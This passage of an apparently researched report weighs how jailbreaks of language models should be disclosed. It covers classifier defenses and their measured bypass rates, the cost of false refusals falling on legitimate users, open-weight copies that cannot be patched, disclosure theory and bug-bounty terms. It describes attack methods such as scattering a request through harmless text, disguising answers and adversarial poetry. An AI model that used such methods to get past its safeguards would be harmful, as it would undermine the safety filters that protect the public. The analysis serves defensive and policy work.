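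Further tests revealed two broader weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a longer harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded by having the classifier check the request and the answer together, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognise. This comes closer to removing a cause than blocking the reported examples would, but it fixes a gap in what the classifier checks, and the underlying model may be as likely to answer as before.

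They tested four versions of the system. A bypass counts as serious here if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Serious bypasses found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt for comparison | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
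| Request and answer checked together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper version in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no method that worked on all eight questions. This is a strong result, but the counts are small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about four serious bypasses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result also depends on the testers' skill. Participants in the bug bounty found no method that got answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

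Attackers who get past such filters may also receive worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, and measured how well Claude Opus 4 could still answer difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. They warn that attackers can probably find disguises that worsen the answers less.

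The classifiers in these tests cover only the four kinds of weapon, so the 12 withheld poems on other subjects would need other safeguards.

Results for one defence also don't transfer reliably to other settings. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 defences, tested representative ones on two small open-weight models, and found that how well a defence worked depended heavily on the model and the attack. They also found that when a model acts as an agent, a filter can block the final answer after the model has already taken unsafe steps, such as misusing a tool. A test that counts only final answers would record that as a success.

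### The cost of a broad repair

The more broadly a developer defines what to block, the more harmless requests the model refuses. Blocking only the 20 poems affects no ordinary users, but blocking all verse would get in the way of people writing harmless poetry. Claude v1.3's refusal of harmless role play was an early example of this problem, and Anthropic's June 2026 fix to Fable 5 interrupted ordinary programming work more often. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding more safety feedback during training often makes models refuse too much and become less useful.

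Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues compare that 0.38% with the 0.05% of traffic that their final version refused, but this makes the improvement look larger than it does in the table. The earlier design refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic when they rebuilt and measured it. The reduction in computing is more impressive, since the final version needs about 3.5% as much as the rebuilt design.

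Even a 0.05% refusal rate can mean many mistaken refusals, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 out of ten million requests are real attempts to get weapons information. The filter refuses 5,000 requests, so even if it catches every attempt, at least 4,900 of its refusals, or 98%, are mistakes. These mistakes probably fall mostly on people with legitimate work in the forbidden subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that one component of their system, which reads the model's internal activity, flagged harmless scientific questions more often than a separate classifier did.

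This drawback gives developers a reason to repair only the reported examples. They can measure complaints from ordinary users every day, but they can't see most of the attacks that a broader repair would have prevented.

### Copies that nobody can repair

All of these repairs require the developer to control the model, and a developer doesn't control downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Maple and colleagues note that such models "cannot be centrally patched", and an attacker has good reason to keep the version with the weakness.

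Classifiers and account monitoring don't help with these copies either. A developer can release a classifier alongside the model, but someone running the model on their own computer can leave it out. They also have no account to monitor or close, and they can make thousands of attempts without anyone noticing. Companies that host open-weight models online can add filters and replace old versions, which protects against attackers who depend on those services.

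Old versions of a model can stay popular for a long time. Maple and colleagues selected models partly by their downloads in the previous month, and their list for 2026 includes Qwen 2.5 7B, which Alibaba released in September 2024. A jailbreak that works on such a model can remain useful for years after the model's developer has turned to newer versions.

A published jailbreak may still add less risk for an open-weight model than its permanence suggests, because someone with the parameters can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Retraining takes more skill than pasting a prompt, but it doesn't depend on the published jailbreak. The published idea matters most to people who can run a model but not retrain it.

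## Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing an attack reveals the weakness to the people who could repair it and the people who could exploit it at the same time. Security specialists have argued for more than two decades about which group gains more. Both sides of this debate have good arguments, often about different kinds of weakness.

### The case for openness

A researcher can privately warn only the defenders they know about. Icaro Lab could write to the nine providers whose models it tested with poems, but not to every company that runs an open-weight model or every academic who might design a better filter. Publication can reach all of them, and the idea alone may be enough for them to start work. Working without the poems, Queiroz (2025) noticed in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* that the poetry study covered only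 English and Italian, and listed what a test in Portuguese would have to vary, such as metre and rhythm.

Publication also pressures developers to fix weaknesses. A developer that hears about a weakness privately may postpone the repair because it costs money, it may annoy customers by blocking harmless requests, and the people harmed by misuse may not be customers. Delay becomes more embarrassing once customers and journalists know about the weakness.

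Openness also lets other people check the researchers' claims. Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, disagreed with the decision to withhold the poems. He wrote in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a post of 28 November 2025 on his blog Schneier on Security, that the researchers "should release their data", but gave no further reasons.

Queiroz made the complaint in more detail. Language models wrote most of the verse in the study and also judged the answers, so a mistake common to such models could affect both the test and its marking. Outsiders would normally check the material for such mistakes, but Queiroz argues that withholding the poems makes the study harder to audit and hinders "peer validation". He also cites a critic who dismissed the paper as marketing, a charge that is harder to answer when readers have to take the results on trust.

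An outsider can still write new poems and try them. If these succeed, they support the general claim that verse weakens refusals. If they fail, the original result may have been wrong, the new poems may have been worse, or the developer may have fixed the model since. An outsider would need to read the original poems to check whether they contained the requests the researchers describe.

### The case for restraint

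A researcher who withholds a prompt can still publish it later, but nobody can recall a prompt once others have copied it. Waiting therefore keeps both choices open while the researcher finds out whether a repair is possible. Meanwhile, the weakness remains and other defenders go without the information, but the researcher can end that harm at any time by publishing.

Some weaknesses, such as those in downloaded copies of an open-weight model, have no good fix. Knowing about them helps defenders much less, but attackers can still use the information.

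Developers can also get what they need for many repairs without publication. Peng and colleagues built useful filters from one successful example of each jailbreak strategy, and a researcher can email such an example to a developer. Publishing the 20 poems would do little for a developer that already had them. People who want to check the study would gain most, along with smaller companies that nobody thought to contact.

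Publishing prompts can also ruin them as a test. Suppose a model answers 60% of harmful poems and its developer trains it to refuse the 20 published ones. A retest with those 20 would give a success rate of 0%, while new poems might still succeed 60% of the time. This can also happen by accident, because companies collect training text from the internet and may pick up the prompts. Keeping the prompts private, as Maple and colleagues do with their attack prompts, avoids this problem but requires outsiders to trust whoever runs the test.

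### Swire's model of disclosure

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to explain why sensible people disagree so sharply about secrecy. He began with two slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from computer-security experts and "loose lips sink ships" from the Second World War. In his model, whether a disclosure helps security depends on how much attackers learn from it that they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders. These two factors give four cases.

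| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: publishing makes little difference | Open source: publish |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep the secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

Open-source developers tend to assume that disclosure will teach attackers little and that many reviewers will improve the code. Military planners tend to assume that disclosure will help attackers a lot and defenders little. A new jailbreak idea probably helps both sides a lot, so Swire's scheme favours sharing it with selected defenders. An old one that still works helps attackers less, so the case for publishing it openly is stronger.

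Swire also explains why secrecy tends to work worse for computers than for military bases. A hidden defence is most useful against the first attack, before anyone has learned from it. If attackers can easily try again and again, they will gradually find out what the defender has hidden. Swire gives surveillance as a case where secrecy helps a lot, since people who don't know that somebody is listening have little to learn from. A chatbot is close to the other extreme, because an attacker can learn from every attempt.

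Swire's model doesn't specify how much help counts as "a lot". *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) praised the model but called it only semi-mathematical, because Swire ranks the factors as high or low without giving numbers. In a mailing-list reply, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, Byrden (2004) raised the more basic objection that Swire had implicitly treated disclosure as covering every detail, which even supporters of disclosure don't recommend.

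Byrden's objection matters for jailbreaks because researchers can publish one part of a jailbreak and withhold another. The idea of adversarial poetry may belong in a different cell of the table from the finished poems. Publishing the idea alerts defenders the researchers don't know about, and sending the poems privately to developers gives them material they can use to make a fix. Splitting disclosure this way works less well if an attacker needs only the idea, as may be true of poetry.

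### Why vendors may need a deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses an economic model to study how publication puts pressure on software vendors. In the model, a public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and a vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for faster work, but its users suffer much of the damage from attacks, so it tends to release the patch later than would be best for society. The public body can hurry the vendor by shortening the secret period.

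In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records of real software flaws to test whether disclosure speeds up repairs. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. This is good evidence that openness speeds up repairs, but only for flaws that vendors know how to patch. When nobody knows how to fix a flaw, pressure can't produce a repair, and a developer in a hurry might just block the published examples.

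A different model is less favourable to disclosure. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game between vendors, a hacker and users who must decide whether installing an update is worth the effort. A vendor that releases an update also discloses the flaw. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. This makes sense because a hacker who can search easily would probably have found the flaw anyway, while one who can't may learn about it only from the update. By this reasoning, publishing a jailbreak adds the least risk when the jailbreak is easy to discover.

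### Why AI research may differ from software bugs

In software security, the usual view is that disclosure helps defence more often than not. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion without checking whether the reasons for it apply to AI. They assess the benefit to attackers by asking whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They assess the benefit to defenders by asking whether publication leads more people to work on defences, whether an adequate defence exists, and how easily it can spread.

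When a paper reveals a software bug, a programmer can usually correct the faulty code, and the vendor can send the same correction to millions of machines. Misuse of AI can be harder to counter because it often exploits people or institutions instead of code. If a paper helps people make convincing fake videos, for example, a vendor can't correct viewers' judgment with a software update.

Jailbreaks are somewhere in between. The exploited product usually has an owner who can add a filter, much as a vendor can patch a program. But the weakness isn't a few faulty lines of code, and a repair may cover only some versions of the attack. Once a jailbreak has produced a fraudulent email, the developer can't stop the recipient from being fooled. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before ChatGPT existed and were mainly concerned with research that gives people new abilities, so their warning applies more directly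 to a paper about generating fake videos than to one about getting past a chatbot's refusals.

They also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use a paper but not to have found its contents alone. A paper gives little to experts who already know the method or to people who can't follow it. The zone is probably wide for adversarial poetry, because many people who would never have thought of the attack can write a verse. Printing the finished poems would widen it further.

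### A timing example

Suppose a researcher finds a weakness in a system that people will use for another 24 months. If the researcher publishes everything today, attackers need half a month to build a working attack. The developer needs 3 months to fix the weakness after learning of it. If the researcher tells nobody, an attacker finds the weakness independently after 12 months. Exposure is the time during which attackers have a working attack and the system has no fix.

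| The researcher's choice | Exposure if a fix takes 3 months | Exposure if no fix is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 months | 24 − 0.5 = 23.5 months |
| Tell nobody | 24 − 12 = 12 months | 24 − 12 = 12 months |
| Tell the developer and publish after the fix | None | No fix to wait for |

If a fix is possible, private notice is the best option, and immediate publication is still much better than permanent silence. If no fix is possible, immediate publication nearly doubles the exposure, and silence is better whenever independent discovery would take longer than the half month that readers need to build the attack.

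Private notice works so well in this example partly because the developer starts work at once. If the developer felt no pressure and took 15 months, an attacker would find the weakness after 12 months and have 3 months to use it, slightly longer than with immediate publication. The example also assumes that a finished fix reaches everyone immediately, but the DNS patches of 2008 did not.

If an attacker already has a working attack on the first day, users are exposed for 3 months whether the weakness is published or reported privately. Publication would at least warn users, who might protect themselves by switching off the affected feature within a week. But Arora, Telang and Xu found that if only some users can protect themselves, early disclosure can leave the others worse off. When an attacker uses a chatbot to help attack someone, the victim usually has no setting to switch off.

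The example also counts every month of exposure equally, however many attackers there are. Suppose 100 people would use a published attack, but only 5 would have it if one of them discovered it independently and shared it with a few friends. Publication would then lead to 250 attacker-months of exposure (100 attackers for 2.5 months), and silence to only 60 (5 attackers for 12 months). By this measure, silence would do better even though the weakness stayed open longer. Neither way of counting measures damage, because some attacks need only a day to cause serious harm.

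### How often somebody else finds the same weakness

The 12-month figure in the example is invented. Researchers have tried to measure independent discovery of software flaws, mainly because governments wanted to know whether they could safely keep flaws secret for their own use. If rivals would soon find the same flaws, secrecy would leave a country's own citizens exposed for little gain.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Each used a zero-day flaw, meaning one for which no fix had been released to the public. They found that outsiders typically discovered and disclosed 0.87% of such a stockpile within 90 days and about 5.7% within a year. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40%. They estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average,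 though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

Other data gave higher figures. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that independent researchers rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws in its data, with rates from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9% for its Android operating system. Those figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version put the overall rate at 15% to 20%, but Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in it in *What You See Is What You Get*.

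These rates are low enough to change the ranking in the example, which assumed that independent discovery was certain at 12 months. If the chance is instead 5.7% a year, it is about 11% over 24 months, and the average exposure from silence falls from 12 months to about 1.4. That is less than the 2.5 months from immediate publication, even though a fix is possible. Silence and publication lead to equal exposure at a yearly rate of a little under 11%. The figure from Herr and colleagues is higher, but it isn't clearly a yearly rate, so it can't show which option leads to less exposure.

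Private notice is still the best option at any of these rates. Even if attackers already knew of the weakness in 10% of cases when the researcher found it, average exposure during a 3-month repair would be only 0.3 months.

Rediscovery may also cluster soon after the original find. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened in the first month after the original disclosure, possibly because several people adopt a new tool or technique at the same time and find the same flaws with it. A low yearly average may therefore understate the chance that someone else will soon find a weakness that a researcher has just found with a popular new method.

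In both studies, attackers who keep their discoveries secret are hard to count. The cyber-policy researcher Jason Healey objected that RAND's rate misses flaws that others rediscover and keep secret (The Intercept, 2017). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly distinguishes the rate at which flaws become public, which RAND measured, from the rate at which adversaries find them in secret, which matters more to critics of government secrecy. The public rate could overstate the adversaries' rate, because many people who report flaws are harmless, or understate it, because spies don't report theirs.

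Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who find flaws for private use may look for different kinds of flaws, and use different techniques, than people who publish them. This could explain why the two groups found so few of the same flaws. Chatbot users, in contrast, mostly type requests into the same few products, so independent discovery of a simple jailbreak is probably faster than the software figures suggest. For example, the researcher who built a jailbreak from a prompt for test transcripts had unknowingly reused published techniques. But this is only one case, and nobody has measured a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks.

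### The facts behind the disagreement

Icaro Lab's reason for withholding its poems shows how much depends on how quickly attackers would rediscover the method. Queiroz (2026), in *Versificação Adversarial em Português como Operador de Jailbreak em LLMs*, quotes the lab's explanation to WIRED that writing such poems is "probably easier than one might think, which is precisely why we're being cautious". That ease can also be a reason to publish the poems, because attackers may find an easy method without help. The lab's caution makes more sense if the method is easy to use but hard to think of, because many people could then use it only after learning of it from someone else. But that would also be a reason to withhold the idea, which the lab published.

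A flaw's severity can also be a reason either to disclose it or to withhold it. Ablon and Bogart describe the view that anyone who finds a dangerous flaw should disclose it immediately if an adversary has any chance of finding it too, so that the vendor can patch it. In biology, people have used severity to argue for withholding details, as the US advisory board at first did with the H5N1 papers. Severity favors quick disclosure when a repair is likely and withholding when no repair exists. A jailbreak for weapons instructions doesn't clearly fit either case, because a filter may stop most attempts but still let a dangerous one through.

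The answer also depends on who reads the paper and how quickly they act. Google's report on government-backed attackers showed that finished prompts reach people who want to misuse them. A large developer's safety staff will probably read any paper that names their model, but a small company that added an open-weight model to its website may never hear of it. New attacks often take weeks or months to enter safety benchmarks, far longer than Fang and colleagues' agents needed to rebuild an attack. If attackers adopt such agents before the slower defenders do, publishing will favour attackers for at least those weeks, even when a fix is possible.

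## What can a disclosure policy reasonably do?

A disclosure policy can't control how quickly attackers or small companies read a paper, but it can set rules for whom researchers tell about an attack first and how much they tell each reader. Most current rules come from software security, where a flaw usually has one owner and a fix, so some of them fit jailbreaks poorly.

### Private notice with a deadline

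Private notice lowers the risk during the repair, because the developer can start work before readers of the paper can start building the attack. A deadline discourages the developer from putting the repair off. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days and publishes its report at the deadline if users still have no fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the developer finishes in time, the team publishes 30 days after the fix comes out, so that people can install it first. A fix on day 85 therefore leads to publication on day 115.

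A deadline can't supply the people needed to fix flaws. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Many of the reports may be recent, and Anthropic may not hear of every patch, so the final share will probably be higher. But most of the flaws apparently remained unpatched after Anthropic reported them.

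A deadline is harder to enforce for jailbreaks because there may be no fix when it passes. The researcher then has to expose users or back down, and backing down makes developers take the next deadline less seriously. The researcher can instead apply the deadline only to the idea, publishing the class of weakness on day 90 and keeping the prompts private. This embarrasses a slow developer without giving attackers a ready-made attack. It helps less with an attack like adversarial poetry, where the idea is most of what an attacker needs.

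In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing some information much earlier. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but it would still withhold the technical details until the deadline (Willis, 2025). The early notice is meant for companies that build products from other firms' components, such as chips and their drivers. These companies often pass a fix on to users long after the original vendor has written it.

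Willis expected the notice to draw more public attention to unfixed flaws, some of it unwelcome to vendors whose products nobody else builds on, but denied that it would help attackers. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the policy. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed new reports to Apple and identified the product only by phrases such as "Image Frameworks".

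Willis is probably right about notices that brief. All complex software contains undiscovered flaws, so news of one more barely narrows the search. Kaminsky's announcement of the DNS flaw revealed more, because it gave outsiders the type of attack and a patch to study. An equally brief notice about a chatbot would usually reveal little too. Anthropic has argued that no provider can currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The notice would reveal more if skilled testers had tried and failed to break the model, because they would learn that further effort might succeed. The benefit of a notice is also uncertain, because a company that has built a product on the model can use the warning only if it can add its own filter or switch something off.

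### Telling several developers at once

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and warning one company doesn't protect the other companies' customers. Warning them all protects more people but makes a leak more likely. If each of nine companies had an independent 2% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or about 17%. The real chance may be much lower when every recipient has a reason to keep quiet. About 150 vendors knew of the DNS flaw before July 2008, and none is known to have leaked it.

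A researcher who finds a jailbreak may first have trouble finding anyone to tell. Rich Barton-Cooper, who had turned a prompt for test transcripts into a jailbreak, began reporting it in September 2025, using official channels where he could find them and informal ones elsewhere. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how he sent the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, screenshots of extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company's Grok models later resisted the jailbreak much better, so somebody may have acted on the report without telling him. Other developers fixed the weakness, and some released new leading models that still had it.

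Adam Gleave, the co-author, runs FAR.AI and knows people at many of the developers. He has found that they listen but dispute how severe a finding is and decide for themselves when to fix it. Google leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It asks users to report bad answers through the product instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that they could report individual answers but not describe a method. They also disagree with Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

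Longpre and Appel (2025) called for better reporting and coordination in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The paper they were introducing, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, lists three obstacles: the AI field has no culture of reporting flaws, few channels for reporting them, and no legal protection for outside testers.

Some of the same people have since built a tool for the second obstacle. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more of form-filling. Their system, FLARE-AI, requires six fields and prepares a single report for every developer, coordinator and database that the flaw concerns. In July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It saves the researcher time but can't make a company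 read or act on the report.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would also grade reports, warn all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy. They base this on CERT/CC, which coordinated the DNS repair. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) instead proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce the attacks and authorise public disclosure. A government can put more pressure on a slow developer than a charity can. But governments sometimes keep software flaws secret for their own use, and in the Fable 5 case officials kept the report from the public while customers lost access to the model. Either kind of body would also accumulate working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal.

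### Bounties and legal protection

A bounty gives someone who finds an attack a reason to report it to the developer instead of selling it on the black market. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so an honest researcher without legal protection may prefer to say nothing. In 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks, and the terms of those routes differed widely even within one company.

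| Route | What it accepts | Reward | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal biological information | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Jailbreaks for cyberattacks | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic's safety e-mail address | Any jailbreak | None stated | The policy does not clearly say |
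| OpenAI's private biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal biological information | Up to $50,000 | GPT-5.5 terms put all findings under a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Jailbreaks excluded | None | Does not apply |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak without consent, "even resolved ones", but allows Anthropic to publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, though it invites researchers to apply to its private ones. It raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 when it made its private biology programme permanent.

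These terms keep artifacts away from attackers, but they also keep the idea from other defenders, and they have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be clearly free to warn the other companies. Anthropic expects more openness from others. When it finds flaws in their software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a patch appears.

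This difference has a reasonable defence. A patched program no longer contains the flaw, but a repaired chatbot may still fail against a variant of the old jailbreak, so the old prompts stay useful to attackers for longer. That justifies keeping the prompts secret well beyond 45 days, but not forbidding a researcher to say what kind of weakness the model had a year after the repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest agreements that keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but allow a general description of the weakness after a fix or an agreed period.

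The legal protection is also limited. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its rules for research on its computer systems, and to acknowledge reports within three working days. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of the models. Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports at a separate e-mail address but doesn't say whether its promise not to sue covers the people who send them. It also asks anyone who finds a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately, a step that FLARE-AI is supposed to remove.

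### Changing what the paper contains

A researcher can also cut the mechanism from the paper and name only the class of weakness. This makes the attack harder to find as well as harder to build, so it leaves more of the total work to the attacker than withholding prompts does. It can't protect an idea that fits in the title. It also deprives other researchers of the information they would need to explain the weakness or design a defence against the whole family of attacks.

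When Barton-Cooper reported which components of his jailbreak mattered most, he numbered them instead of naming them, so readers still don't know which to copy. He did publish success rates for individual models, although he worried that they might lead attackers to the weakest ones. MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, publishes an overall result for each model but withholds the results for individual hazards and types of attack.

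Even a very short description can disclose how an attack works. 0DIN, a bounty programme Mozilla started for AI flaws, publishes summaries of the jailbreaks it receives without the prompts. The entries on 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page are only a few sentences long, yet most of them explain how the attack disguises a request. The ten entries are all rated "low" severity, although five have the highest score shown, 100. The low ratings may be why 0DIN publishes this much, but the page doesn't define what the score measures.

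Publishing a defence along with the idea helps defenders whom the researcher never managed to warn. A small company that hosts an open-weight model could install a ready-made filter the day it reads the paper. The defence doesn't protect people attacked with downloaded copies of the model, and building and testing it can take longer than finding the attack did. Attackers can also run a published filter on their own computers and try variants of the attack until one gets through, without a company noticing the failed attempts. A researcher can reduce this problem by giving the filter to hosting companies first and publishing only a description, though the smallest companies will then probably not receive it.

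Researchers sometimes publish early because they fear someone else will get the credit. A cryptographic hash function can remove that reason. It turns a document into a short string, and nobody can feasibly produce a different document with the same string. The researcher publishes the string today and the document a year later, and anyone can check that they match. The researcher should add a long random number to the document before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise hash guesses about a short text to test them.

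A timestamped submission takes little effort, but it proves only that the researcher had the text on that date. It doesn't show that the attack worked, and a dishonest researcher could register a hundred guesses and later reveal only the right one. An independent reviewer who sees the evidence at the time can rule that out. Maple and colleagues recommend timestamped submissions to preserve credit and settle disputes, along with secure storage and outside verification.

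### Controlled access and review

Controlled access keeps sensitive files from the general public while letting some outsiders check the claims. It excludes people who can't pass the vetting or don't want to give their names, but a vetted person can still leak the files. Someone also has to judge applications for as long as the files stay sensitive. Well-known institutions will tend to be approved more easily than independent researchers, who find many jailbreaks.

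Access can also come in tiers, with stricter conditions for more dangerous material. The biosecurity organisation IBBIS manages tiered access to data from a 2025 Microsoft-led study of how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. A separate organisation like this can keep answering requests for access after the researchers have moved on. Officials in the H5N1 case had no such scheme ready.

The terms also have to cover what recipients may pass on. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected partners access to the Mythos model to look for security flaws. At first the partners had to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the rules in May to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under normal disclosure practice. If the terms don't allow such sharing, controlled access can keep recipients' discoveries hidden.

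Review before publication can catch a dangerous detail that the researchers no longer notice, such as an instruction in an appendix that produces the withheld prompts. It can also lead to more disclosure. MLCommons sent its preliminary results and its disclosure plan to members and outside experts. Child-safety experts advised that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that fight it, and MLCommons now expects to do so in future releases. A member organisation said that results this sensitive should be published only with margins of error. The current benchmark doesn't provide these, so MLCommons is withholding the results for now.

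Conferences are less dependable for this review. Some large AI conferences can refer a submission to ethics reviewers, but by then the researchers may already have put the paper online. Submission rules can also encourage disclosure. Maple and colleagues note that the makers of JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, require participants to release their attack material openly. International standards may eventually give more consistent guidance. MLCommons helped prepare expert advice on disclosure for ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a series of standards on testing AI, and plans to contribute more, which suggests that the work is unfinished.

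### Rules for deciding how much to release

The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 has unusually explicit disclosure rules. Maple and colleagues weigh how severe a weakness is, how well it transfers to other models, how easily someone could use it many times, and how easily it can be patched. They treat every release as irreversible. They also judge material by the worst realistic harm it could do, whereas a cost-benefit analysis would normally use the expected harm.

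For each type of hazard, Maple and colleagues also ask whether the content has any lawful use and whether attackers lack mainly information or mainly materials. The second question covers part of the argument about tacit knowledge. They scrutinised child sexual exploitation, whose content has no lawful use, as closely as weapons of mass harm, where they think attackers need specialised knowledge. For the weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models tested.

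These rules list factors to consider but give no method for combining them. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak improves on the attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. Raters may raise the result but not lower it.

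The third and fourth scores roughly separate artifacts from ideas. Publishing an idea gives the jailbreak the highest score for ease of access, but withholding the prompts can keep down its score for ease of use. CNAS similarly treats an openly published prompt as more widespread than an openly published technique.

Anthropic's draft is less clear about simple ideas that nobody has published. A technique gets no points for being easy to obtain if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but full points if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. Before November 2025, a rater could have defended either score for adversarial poetry. The draft handles changes over time well. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every scanner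 can detect the flaw, so the attacker gains nothing.

The most restrictive choice is to publish nothing, or only that a weakness exists. This prevents the paper from adding to the risk, but it leaves the weakness open to anyone who finds it independently. It also stops outsiders from checking the claim, and an unchecked claim of danger can also do damage, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Non-publication therefore suits only a small class of attacks, and someone outside the research team should confirm that an attack belongs in it. The researchers should also set a date to reconsider, because withholding an attack no longer protects anyone once it has appeared elsewhere.

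### Three invented cases

The following cases apply the MLCommons criteria to attacks that differ mainly in who can fix the flaws they exploit and how bad the worst outcome could be.

| | Flaw in one hosted chatbot | Idea that works on open-weight models | Idea whose worst use is mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Fraudulent e-mails, because a filter fails to check one kind of uploaded file | Fraudulent e-mails from six downloadable models | Detailed help with a biological weapon from several models |
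| Severity | Moderate | Moderate | Catastrophic at worst |
| Transferability | One product | Six models and probably more | Several hosted and downloadable models |
| Scalability | High until the repair | High | Low, because few people could use the answers |
| Patchability | A few days' work | None for downloaded copies | Filters on hosted models only |
| Disclosure the criteria favour | Nearly everything, after the repair | The idea at most, with all artifacts withheld | Existence at most |

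The hosted chatbot is the easiest case. The researcher tells the company, waits for the repair, and then publishes the mechanism and a proof of concept, which no longer works. Readers can check the finding, and other companies can look for the same gap in their own filters. The researcher should still test the repair with new files before publishing, since the company may have blocked only the examples it received. If the company hasn't replied after 90 days, the criteria favour publishing the class of weakness, because a repair would take only days and publicity may prompt one. The criteria don't settle whether to name the kind of file, because naming it would help customers protect themselves but also give attackers nearly the whole attack.

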